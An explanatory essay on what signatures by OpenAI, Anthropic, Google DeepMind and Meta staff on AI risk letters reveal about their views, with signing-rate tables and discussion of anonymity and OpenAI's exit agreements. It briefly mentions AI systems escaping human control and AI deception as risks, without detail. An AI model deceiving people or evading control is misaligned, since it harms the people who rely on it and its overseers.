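# Frontier lab employees' signatures on AI risk statements as evidence of their views

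## What a signature can show about a person's views

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023, their employees have signed several open letters about the dangers of AI. One is a single sentence on human extinction. Others support a California bill or ask for freedom to raise concerns in public, a halt to AI development, or tools to control its pace.

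Readers give such signatures unusual weight because of who the signers are. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, says of insiders like Evan Hubinger, "They are the people doing the work." Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Also in September 2026, a resignation post by another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the public reaction as a question: why race toward a technology that its own builders believe could destroy us?

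"Its own builders" refers to a group, but Coxon and Hubinger are only two people. A letter with many signatures seems to provide the missing evidence about the group. Fortune (2026) cited a July 2026 staff letter as a sign that concern inside the labs appeared to be "ramping up".

### Why signatures stand in for surveys

The obvious way to learn what a group thinks is to survey a representative sample of it. Pollsters regularly do this with the general public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five national polls from a single year in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Public evidence about the views of lab staff is limited.

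A lab can poll its own employees, as Anthropic has done. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the employees' and US adults' answers to much the same questions. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), reports that 1,334 employees replied over four days in August 2026. The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how widely firms will adopt it, how far it will work on its own, how much time it will save, and whether displaced workers will find new jobs. The poll found that 91% of the responding staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but it did not ask about catastrophe, so it doesn't show how many of them fear one.

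Other work addresses the question more directly, but covers fewer people or a less certain population. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former lab staff. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewers had looked partly for people who had published on that subject, and found ten of the 25 through referrals and professional contacts. The interviewer later wrote about the study in the newsletter The Attack Surface, and offered staff signatures as the next piece of evidence. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, Perrigo (2024) quoted the co-author of a government-commissioned report as saying that the level of concern among lab workers "is difficult to overstate",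 a description that is hard to convert into a percentage.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. "AI researchers" includes academics as well as lab staff, so most lab staff may not share that view. Letters are of interest because they at least give the signatories' names and employers.

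### A statement that is also an act

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they do. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, in work on consumers. If a shopper can afford either apples or pears and buys apples, an observer can infer a preference for apples without asking. The method is appealing because people can answer a question carelessly or to please the questioner, whereas a purchase costs them money. But the observer must know what else the shopper could have bought, because buying apples reveals very little if the shop had run out of pears.

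A signature on a risk statement is much like a survey answer, in that people can sign a sentence they half believe. But signing in public also has consequences for the signer, as a purchase does for the buyer. Strictly, it shows that signing seemed better to this person than not signing, all things considered. They may have believed in the danger, but they may also have been loyal to a colleague who wrote the text, generally favored regulation, or wanted to have been on the right side early.

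The organisers of these letters openly want signatures to influence what people say and believe. The page that carries the 2023 extinction statement, *Statement on AI Risk*, gives two aims: to make it easier to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. Common knowledge means that each person knows a thing and also knows that the others know it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. This is a good reason to sign, but it makes the list somewhat harder to use as a poll, because the signer is partly trying to change what others believe about the group.

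Most signers go on working at their lab. If signing counts as evidence of a person's views, so does keeping the job, which is a much larger act than adding a name to a web page. But staying doesn't show that signers are unworried. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a pledge under which researchers would pause their work on stated conditions, starts from the observation that many researchers have concerns and carry on regardless, "for any number of reasons". For example, someone who expects a less careful replacement has a reason to stay, however alarmed they are. Neither staying nor signing is enough to establish what a person believes, so other evidence is needed.

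### What a signature depends on

Whether an employee signs a letter depends on what they believe, whether they accept the text and its request, whether anyone asked them in time, and what they would gain or lose by signing. Because of the last three factors, the share of staff who sign can differ from the share who are concerned.

A signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sincerely sign a statement that the risk deserves attention.

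Accepting the text is a separate matter, because most letters combine a diagnosis with a request. An engineer who thinks the danger is grave may still think a particular bill is badly drafted, or distrust the government the letter addresses. Another who is barely worried may sign because the request looks sensible for other reasons. A narrow request therefore loses some worried people, while a vague one attracts people who agree about little else. Signers may also want something different from what the text requests. Schulman, for example, added to the comment quoted above that the labs should start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved, although the statement is a request to the US government.

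Whether an employee was asked to sign probably matters. A letter usually travels through friends, group chats and teams over a few days or weeks, and an employee who is on leave, in a distant office, or not friends with the right people may first hear of it from the news. The people it does reach tend to resemble the people who started it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, shows how much this kind of selection can distort a picture. Before the event, the median attendee put the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40–60%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to nearly the same question was 5%. The study attributes the gap in part to self-selection, along with differences in the populations, wording, answer format and date. The audience for a talk on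 AI risk is a poor guide to what people in general think of the risk, and so are the signatures on a letter that spreads among safety-minded colleagues.

A signer also risks annoying a manager, losing a promotion or, in a bad case, losing the job. Even people who have left may have money at stake. The Information recounts that OpenAI was criticised in May 2024 for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company) to keep their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. OpenAI has since removed the policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company and refused to sign the agreement, put about $2 million at risk, 85% of his family's net worth at the time, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns.

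A signature that exposes the signer to a likely loss of this kind is better evidence of conviction than one that carries no risk, because people don't usually accept losses for opinions they hold lightly. The same risk keeps other convinced people off the list, so the signatures that reveal the most about the individual signer can reveal the least about the group. Signing can also carry no risk, or even benefit the signer. If the chief executive has already signed, an employee who adds a name risks little with management and may gain some goodwill. In a small team where everyone else has signed, declining might be the uncomfortable choice.

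### Fifty signers out of how many?

If 50 people sign a letter at a company of 100 employees and 50 sign it at a company of 10,000, the signing rate (signers divided by the number of people in the group) is 50% at the first company and 0.5% at the second. A headline could report both events in the same words. Half the small company's staff have endorsed the text, whatever the other half think, but almost anything could be true of the 9,950 people at the large company who have not signed.

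The signature rate is the number of signers divided by the number of people who could have signed. Without that second number, a count shows only that at least that many people were willing to sign the text. This is enough to refute a claim that nobody inside is worried, but not to support a claim about most staff or about a trend. If a company grew from 10,000 to 20,000 employees and the number of signers rose from 50 to 100, the count would double while the rate stayed at 0.5%.

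Choosing the denominator takes judgement. If the large company employed 400 researchers and the letter circulated only among them, the rate among people who had a real chance to sign would be 50 in 400, or 12.5%. Both figures are correct, but 0.5% is the rate across the whole company and 12.5% is the rate among its researchers. The choice is harder for real companies because Google DeepMind is part of Google and Meta's AI researchers work within Meta. Some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* give their employer as Google and others as Google DeepMind, and Google's whole workforce would be far too large a denominator for either group. Sources also differ on which companies belong in the total. Field and colleagues count xAI as a frontier lab alongside the usual four, while AIWI's survey of lab employees includes xAI and Microsoft AI.

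Former staff should be counted separately. They have no job at the company to lose, although they may still have equity there or hope to work elsewhere in the industry. Some of them left because they were worried, so they are a skewed sample of everyone who ever worked there. They are also not part of the current headcount. If 20 of the small company's 50 signers had already left, the rate among its 100 current employees would be 30%, and dividing 50 by 100 would overstate it by two thirds. People also move between labs. Until resigning, Coxon was a current employee of Anthropic and a former employee of OpenAI, and a careless tally could have counted Coxon under both.

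### Names that nobody can check

All of this assumes the signers are who they say they are. An organiser who accepts any name typed into a web form will eventually list a prankster or someone who never agreed to sign. Asking each signer to reply from a company e-mail address removes most of that risk, but the reply may leave a record on the employer's systems, which nervous employees most want to avoid.

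Anonymous signing is the usual compromise. If the organisers have privately checked the identity of each anonymous signer, the total can stand, though readers must trust the organisers for it. If nobody has checked, the anonymous signers could include outsiders or people who have also signed by name. Reporting the two kinds of signature separately is therefore good practice. akrolsmir (2026) does this in a plain-text copy of the signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*. Anonymity also makes signing less risky, so an anonymous name is weaker evidence of conviction than a public one. But a large anonymous share suggests that many signers thought a public signature would hurt them in some way, which a list of public names cannot show.

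Surveys face the same conflict between checking people and protecting them. AIWI invites lab employees to answer anonymously about barriers to speaking up and how their companies handle concerns, and does not require them to name their employer. To keep impostors out, it recruits through controlled routes, asks about industry details that only an insider would know, and later checks the answers for contradictions. It promises "no metadata collection" but lists monitoring "metadata on survey completion" among its checks. The two statements may refer to different data, but an employee deciding whether to trust the form might want that clarified.

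### Employees who did not sign

The four conditions show why an employee's absence from a list of signatories doesn't establish that they are unconcerned. They may see no serious danger, but they may also reject the particular request, never have received the letter, or fear the consequences of signing. Some employees think the text is too weak, while others dislike joint letters on principle or believe they will achieve more by arguing inside the company. Researchers face a similar problem when they recruit volunteers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, but this doesn't imply that the remaining 157 had no views on automated AI research.

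A missing signature is stronger evidence of disagreement when other explanations can be ruled out. If every employee had received the letter with time to think, the text were mild, signing were anonymous, and most colleagues had signed, a refusal would start to look like disagreement. At the small company with 50 signers out of 100, an observer could plausibly ask the other 50 why they didn't sign. At the large company, the most likely reason any one of the 9,950 non-signers didn't sign may be that the letter never reached them.

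## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement. It calls for the world to make reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" a priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as nuclear war and pandemics. More than 350 people had signed it by its release, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few people from the leading labs had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so the extinction statement is the earliest of the letters with enough lab employees' signatures to be worth counting.

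Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks thought even people in the AI field believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many more would privately admit to concern. The statement was meant to correct this by creating common knowledge. A researcher who worries quietly, and assumes nobody else at work does, can find a colleague's name on the list. For this purpose, the list needs many names, preferably famous ones, but it doesn't need to be representative. A sign-up form also can't record how many people read the statement and disagreed.

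The sentence is 22 words long so that few people would find a reason not to sign. Hendrycks told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also worried that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). The idea of using a single sentence came from David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge and later a co-author of the interview study by Field and colleagues. The design worked, but it also hid where the experts disagree, because each clause the Center left out would have led some people to refuse.

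The statement went first to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI. It then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact, and the form on the Center's website sends each new signer a confirmation message. Each entry on the published list gives a name and usually a job title. The list therefore probably contains few fake signatures. But an email check confirms only the signer's identity, and at least one real signer did not believe what most readers took the statement to mean.

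### What a signer agreed to

Read strictly, the sentence commits a signer to believing that there is some risk of extinction from AI, that people can reduce it, and that reducing it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't specify a probability, a date, a policy, who should act, or how extinction would happen. People can therefore sign it whether they fear that an AI system will escape human control or that a terrorist will use AI to design a pathogen.

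People with very different estimates of the danger could agree with this wording. The world had about eight billion people in 2023, so a signer who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand would calculate an expected loss of eight million lives. That is close to the number of Covid-19 deaths that countries have officially reported, so the comparison with pandemics would seem fair. If the signer put the chance at one in ten, the expected loss would be 800 million lives, a hundred times as many.

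The Center's press release was less careful than the statement. Its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", compares the sizes of two dangers, while the statement only puts reducing them on the same list of priorities. Most of the public saw the headline rather than the sentence that people had signed.

The coverage surprised some signers, including Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School. Two days after the statement's release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as a comparison. He thought AI belonged "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and that he should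 learn not to sign group statements. His name was still on the list of signers in October 2024.

Schneier is one signer among hundreds, and nobody knows how many others read the sentence as he did. In the same post he endorsed a conjecture by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, three critics of the statement. They thought most signatories believe that runaway AI is still some way off and will require a significant scientific advance that nobody can yet foresee. The passage he quotes gives this as an opinion and cites no survey of the signers, but it is plausible and consistent with the statement's wording. Schneier's case shows, at least, that an expert can publicly sign a sentence about extinction without believing that AI could cause it.

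### Who was on the list

Most of the first signers were academics, and most of those academics worked outside AI, though Roose described the first signers as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. *Statement on AI Risk* had 376 names on 31 May 2023, the day after its release, and 689 in an archived copy of 4 October 2024, the fullest version available.

The table lists professors who also hold a post at a lab under that lab. These are David Silver, Elad Hazan and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind, and Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse at Anthropic. The OpenAI total excludes Adam D'Angelo, because he sat on the company's board but ran a different company, Quora. People at Google outside DeepMind have their own row, except for a retired engineer, who is counted under "everyone else".

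| Affiliation | 31 May 2023 | 4 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 33 | 64 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 29 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 15 |
| Meta | 0 | 2 |
| Google outside DeepMind | 5 | 21 |
| Academics tagged "AI Scientists" | 101 | about 160 |
| Other academics | 155 | about 228 |
| Everyone else | 57 | about 170 |
| Total | 376 | 689 |

The two categories of academics follow the Center's own tags, which are rough. Some computer science professors are tagged "Other Notable Figures", and a director of marketing science at Meta is tagged "AI Scientists". "Everyone else" includes executives of other companies, Microsoft staff, nonprofit directors, politicians, journalists, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes.

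On the day after its release, the statement listed 256 academics and 58 employees of the four frontier labs. By October 2024, the number of academics had grown by half, to about 388, and the number of lab employees had nearly doubled, to about 110. Some of the later names may belong to people who signed at the start, because the Center warned signers of a delay before their names appeared. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that concern was spreading inside the labs. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, appears only on the second list, but he was already a safety researcher when the statement was released and was probably concerned then.

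The affiliations also date roughly from the time of signing. Daniel Kokotajlo still appeared under OpenAI in October 2024, months after he resigned. Scott Aaronson appears only as a professor at the University of Texas, although he was working on AI safety at OpenAI when the statement came out. Such errors move a few names from one row to another but don't change the overall pattern.

### Signing rates at the labs

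Turning these counts into rates requires each lab's headcount in mid-2023. Roose (2023) gives a good figure for Anthropic in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, reporting that it had 160 employees that July. The 10 signers at release are about 6% of that number, and the 15 on the fuller list are about 9%. Without the two professors, whom the company may not have counted as employees, the rates are 5% and 8%.

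OpenAI's signing rate depends on which month's headcount is used, because the company was growing quickly. Altman put its staff at 375 in January 2023, according to the Observer, and SQ Magazine gives 770 for November. The second figure may be unreliable, since the same page gives both 2,659 and 6,400 as the headcount for July 2025. If OpenAI grew steadily between January and November, it had about 550 employees when the statement came out, which makes its signing rate about 3% at release and 5% on the fuller list. The most extreme combinations are 15 signers out of 770 employees (2%) and 29 out of 375 (8%).

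Google DeepMind had the most signers of any lab, 64, but the share of its staff who signed is uncertain. Google had created it only that April, by merging DeepMind with the Google Brain team, and a reliable headcount for the merged unit is hard to find. The 64 signers would be about 6% of a staff of 1,000 and less than 3% of a staff of 2,500.

These rates probably understate how many lab employees would have signed if asked. The text spread by word of mouth, and many people may not have seen it before it was in the newspapers. The Center also set a bar for which valid signatures it published, which is why the list is full of professors, directors and lab researchers and has no obvious students. Junior employees could therefore have signed without being listed.

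Roose's reporting from several weeks at Anthropic in 2023 provides other evidence to compare with the company's 9% signing rate. He wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations. One employee routinely had trouble falling asleep because of AI, and another predicted a 20% chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade. A reporter's impressions are weaker evidence than a survey, and the company had invited him in. He also found that many employees were hopeful that researchers could learn to control powerful systems in time. Even so, concern at Anthropic must have been much more common than signing, and it would be absurd to assume that the 91% of staff who didn't sign were unworried.

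The absence of a signature is weak evidence of a person's views on AI risk. Anthropic co-founders Ben Mann and Jack Clark do not appear on either list. Mann was the least worried person Roose met at the company and told him, "I'm actually not too concerned." Clark, who led the company's policy work, was briefing members of Congress about AI risk, so he probably was concerned.

### Executives, founders and safety researchers

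The signers were much more senior than the labs' employees as a whole. Six of the ten from Anthropic at release were co-founders, who made up less than 4% of its employees. The other four were the two professors and two team leads, so the first list included nobody from the company's ordinary staff. At OpenAI, four of the first 15 were executives or co-founders (Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and John Schulman), and those four were less than 1% of the company. Google DeepMind's first 33 included its chief executive, its chief operating officer, its head of information security and another co-founder.

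Founders and senior executives made up 14 of the three labs' 58 signers at release, or about a quarter. Of the 50 people from these labs whose names appeared later, only two were of that rank, Wojciech Zaremba and Srinivas Narayanan of OpenAI. The fuller list is therefore the better guide to what ordinary employees would sign. It includes 23 signers from OpenAI below executive level, about 4% of a staff of 550, and nine from Anthropic who were not co-founders, about 6% of the staff excluding co-founders.

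Safety researchers are harder to count, because their job titles often don't identify them. On the fuller list, five of OpenAI's 29 signers have titles that mention alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), governance or policy. Another 14 are listed only as "Member of Technical Staff", including Collin Burns, Leo Gao and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who all worked on alignment, so the real share was clearly higher than five in 29. At Google DeepMind, Victoria Krakovna is listed as a research scientist and Neel Nanda as a research engineer, although both are well known for safety research.

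This matters because safety researchers chose their jobs partly out of concern about the risk. Their signatures are no doubt sincere, but readers learn little from them that they couldn't already infer from the signers' jobs. A signature from someone who builds data pipelines or trains large models would be more informative. The list includes some of these people, such as Nicholas Joseph, who signed as the leader of Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the main and most expensive stage of building a model.

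Employees of these three labs also risked little by signing, because their chief executives had signed too. It isn't clear how many of the first signers knew that their bosses would sign, but anyone who signed after 30 May could have known from news reports.

### The missing leaders of Meta

The Center noted in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed. Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research, did not sign. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed. The fuller list includes two people from Meta, a research scientist at Meta AI and the director of marketing science.

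Meta's leaders have stated their views, so their missing signatures, unlike most, can safely be read as disagreement. A November 2025 review of company statements by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 letter, records that LeCun called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." Mark Zuckerberg called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said that Meta focused more on present ones. The company's president of global affairs called the subject a "moral panic".

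This inference doesn't extend to the researchers who worked under them. A Meta employee who signed had to publicly contradict the head of the research division, while an OpenAI employee only had to agree with Altman. Roose doesn't say whether Meta was one of the labs that received the text before its release. The small number of signatures from Meta could mean that few people there were worried, that the worried ones kept quiet, or that nobody sent them the text. It was most likely some mixture, since people who think extinction risk is nonsense had a reason to prefer working for LeCun.

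### Did the statement serve the companies?

Many critics regarded the executives' signatures as advertising. Meyer argued that the statement's lack of detail appealed to people like Altman, because the sentence "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" and avoids any concrete step that could limit their options. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* made a similar complaint about hype and contrasted the warning with harms that critics already see, such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what companies are doing now in the name of AI, not about "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

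A related suspicion is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. In the same month as the statement, Altman testified to the US Senate in favour of regulation and met President Biden to discuss it. He also supported requiring the makers of the largest models to obtain a government licence. An established company with lawyers and money can get a licence more easily than a start-up, and the public will accept licensing more readily if it believes that the technology is deadly. However, the theory is rather difficult to test because it can also explain why Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to lose from licensing, refused to sign.

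People usually reply by pointing to the other signers. About two thirds of the signers at release were academics, most of whom had no AI product to sell and nothing to gain from a licensing regime. Hinton had given up a job at Google. Some academic signers had ties to the labs, and a few have since gone to work for one, but the list also includes philosophers, physicists and a professor of art. They can't all have signed to promote an AI product. This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the concern, but it doesn't settle whether Altman was sincere, because Hinton's reasons for signing are not evidence of Altman's.

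The executives' actions at other times help show whether they meant what they signed. The Future of Life Institute notes that Altman published a blog post in 2015 on why people should fear machine intelligence, years before OpenAI had a chatbot to advertise. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but held it back because employees feared misuse. That decision gave a competitor the lead, so it is hard to explain as a bid for publicity. Altman's later record is harder to interpret. By 2025 he was telling Congress that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and writing that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". If he had supported licensing to keep rivals out, he had less reason to drop it once OpenAI was large, but someone deeply worried about extinction would not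 obviously have dropped it either. His signature is evidence of what he was willing to endorse in May 2023, and his views may have changed since.

Some critics argue that people who believed the sentence would stop building the technology. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that stopping is the only responsible choice for a developer who thinks language models carry existential risk. Roose took this to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave three answers. He said that researchers need the most advanced models to study how those models go wrong. He also said that discoveries that make a model more capable often help make it safer, since a system that understands language well can detect when it is breaking its own rules. Finally, he argued that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. Roose found the last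 argument the least convincing because it assumes that Anthropic's motives will survive commercial pressure. Even if these answers are wrong, they show that a person can believe the sentence and keep working at a lab without contradiction.

Ordinary employees are less likely than executives to have signed out of self-interest. Lab staff often own shares in their company, so they too would profit from successful hype, but one more signature on a long list adds practically nothing to the value of a share. A more realistic worry is that they signed because they wanted to agree with their boss or with friends on their team. The suspicion of marketing falls mainly on the 16 founders and senior executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the fuller list. Even if all 16 signed for commercial reasons, 94 other employees of frontier labs also signed the statement.

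## The 2024 right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as the "right-to-warn letter". The letter criticised AI companies, and almost half of the 13 withheld their names. Employees who signed the extinction statement, by contrast, were agreeing with their own chief executives.

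The signatories begin by writing that they believe in the potential of AI but also see risks, ranging from deeper inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to a loss of control over autonomous systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". They present no new evidence for these risks. In footnotes, they quote the AI companies, governments and earlier open letters, including the extinction statement. OpenAI, for example, had written that it would operate "as if these risks are existential".

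The signatories also argue that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. According to the signatories, the companies have only weak duties to share this knowledge with governments, no duty to share it with anyone else, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve illegal acts.

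They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with money that a person had already earned.
2. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protected trade secrets.
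4. It would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. The signatories accepted that employees should first raise concerns anonymously once a process for doing so exists, but they wanted to remain free to go public until then.

None of the letter's four principles would slow AI development or restrict what a company can build. An employee who finds extinction far-fetched could sign because they worry about misinformation or think engineers should be free to criticise their employer. An employee who fears extinction might refuse to sign because the fourth principle protects people who publish company secrets. A signature is therefore better evidence that someone objects to secrecy at the labs than that they expect a catastrophe.

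The signatories' other statements are more informative than the letter, which contains no reports of incidents and no accusations against named companies. Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, a remark quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. William Saunders, another signatory, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He had resigned from OpenAI after losing faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves. He also described long periods when weak security would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, steal OpenAI's most advanced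 models.

### Seven names and six anonymous signers

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives an affiliation for every signatory, including the anonymous ones.

| Affiliation in June 2024 | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

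Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also signed the extinction statement, was the only current employee of any lab who signed by name. Ramana Kumar, another named signatory, had left Google DeepMind. The five named signatories from OpenAI had also left the company. They were Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler.

Nanda had previously worked at Anthropic, which led to some confusion about the group. *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, by Verma and Tiku in the Washington Post, described the signatories as current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is accurate, but Anthropic is included only because of Nanda.

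Three well-known academics, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Their endorsements probably brought it more attention, but the three were not lab employees, and the letter lists them separately from the 13 signatories.

The four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter made up about 0.5% of the company, based on SQ Magazine's figure of 770 staff in November 2023. The true share was probably lower because OpenAI was growing. When the extinction statement came out, 15 people from OpenAI had signed it by name. A year later, no current OpenAI employee signed the right-to-warn letter by name. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI's staff had become less worried, because Altman had signed the extinction statement, while the right-to-warn letter criticized companies like his.

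Readers also have to take the anonymous signers on trust, since the letter doesn't explain how anyone checked who they were. The list is probably accurate, because seven people put their own names and reputations behind it. The pattern of anonymity also makes sense. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI hid their names, compared with two of the seven who had left. Those two no longer had a job at OpenAI to lose, but news reports in the previous three weeks had shown that former employees could lose their vested equity.

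### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, according to Business Insider, so this was a threat to take back much of what people had earned for years of work. A California employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

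Altman replied the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he had not known about it and was embarrassed.

Vox then obtained company documents that made this account harder to believe, because some carried the signatures of Altman and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The blogger Hasnain quotes a separation letter, signed by Kwon, under which departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

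Executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read closely, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew about the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov was working at Anthropic, a competitor, by then, and he made the declaration to support a brief by 12 former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

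Before the end of May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms, and told current staff that it was changing its departure process. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that some former employees, especially prominent safety researchers, never received this message. The author had no direct evidence of this, but noted that people still bound by the agreement would not be free to say so.

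OpenAI had therefore conceded much of the letter's first request, at least on paper, before the letter appeared. Kokotajlo put his equity at risk when he refused to sign the exit agreement, which VentureBeat reported he did so that he could criticise the company. By the time he signed the letter, OpenAI had withdrawn the threat to his equity. His earlier refusal is therefore much stronger evidence of conviction than his signature on the letter.

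### Why the count understates concern

Exit agreements like OpenAI's keep some people from signing a public letter they agree with. Suppose 100 people have left a lab and 40 of them think it is careless about risk. If 30 of those 40 signed the exit agreement to keep their shares, only ten can criticise the lab without risking their savings. If half of those ten hear about a letter in time and like its wording, it gets five signatures. An outsider counting signatures would then estimate that 5% of the former employees think the lab is careless, when 40% do.

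These figures are invented, and the real effect may have been smaller. But the agreement could only have made former employees seem less critical of the company than they were, because it forbade criticism and allowed praise. Its secrecy made the problem worse, because before May 2024 outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was content or contractually silent, and had no reason to suspect that anyone was bound to silence.

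The exit agreement did not yet bind current employees, though those who knew about it could expect to be asked to sign it when they left. Their more immediate worry was dismissal. The signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which is consistent with that fear.

More than 13 insiders probably agreed with the letter, but we can't tell from it whether the number was 30 or 500. The group of possible signers is unusually hard to define, since it includes everyone who had ever worked at a frontier lab. The letter also appealed most to people who felt silenced. A worried employee who felt free to speak, or who trusted managers to listen, had less reason to sign.

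The 13 signatures are still evidence that some people inside the labs were worried, including four who worked at OpenAI at the time and took some risk of exposure by signing. They are also evidence that speaking out carried a financial risk, but the documents that Vox published are much better evidence of this, because they confirm the threat to former employees' equity. Neither the signatures nor the documents show how many lab employees were concerned about catastrophe, or even about OpenAI.

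### Whistleblower protection since the letter

Two of the signatories wrote another letter that August supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The governor vetoed the bill, but in September 2025 he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, which protects some lab employees who report certain risks.

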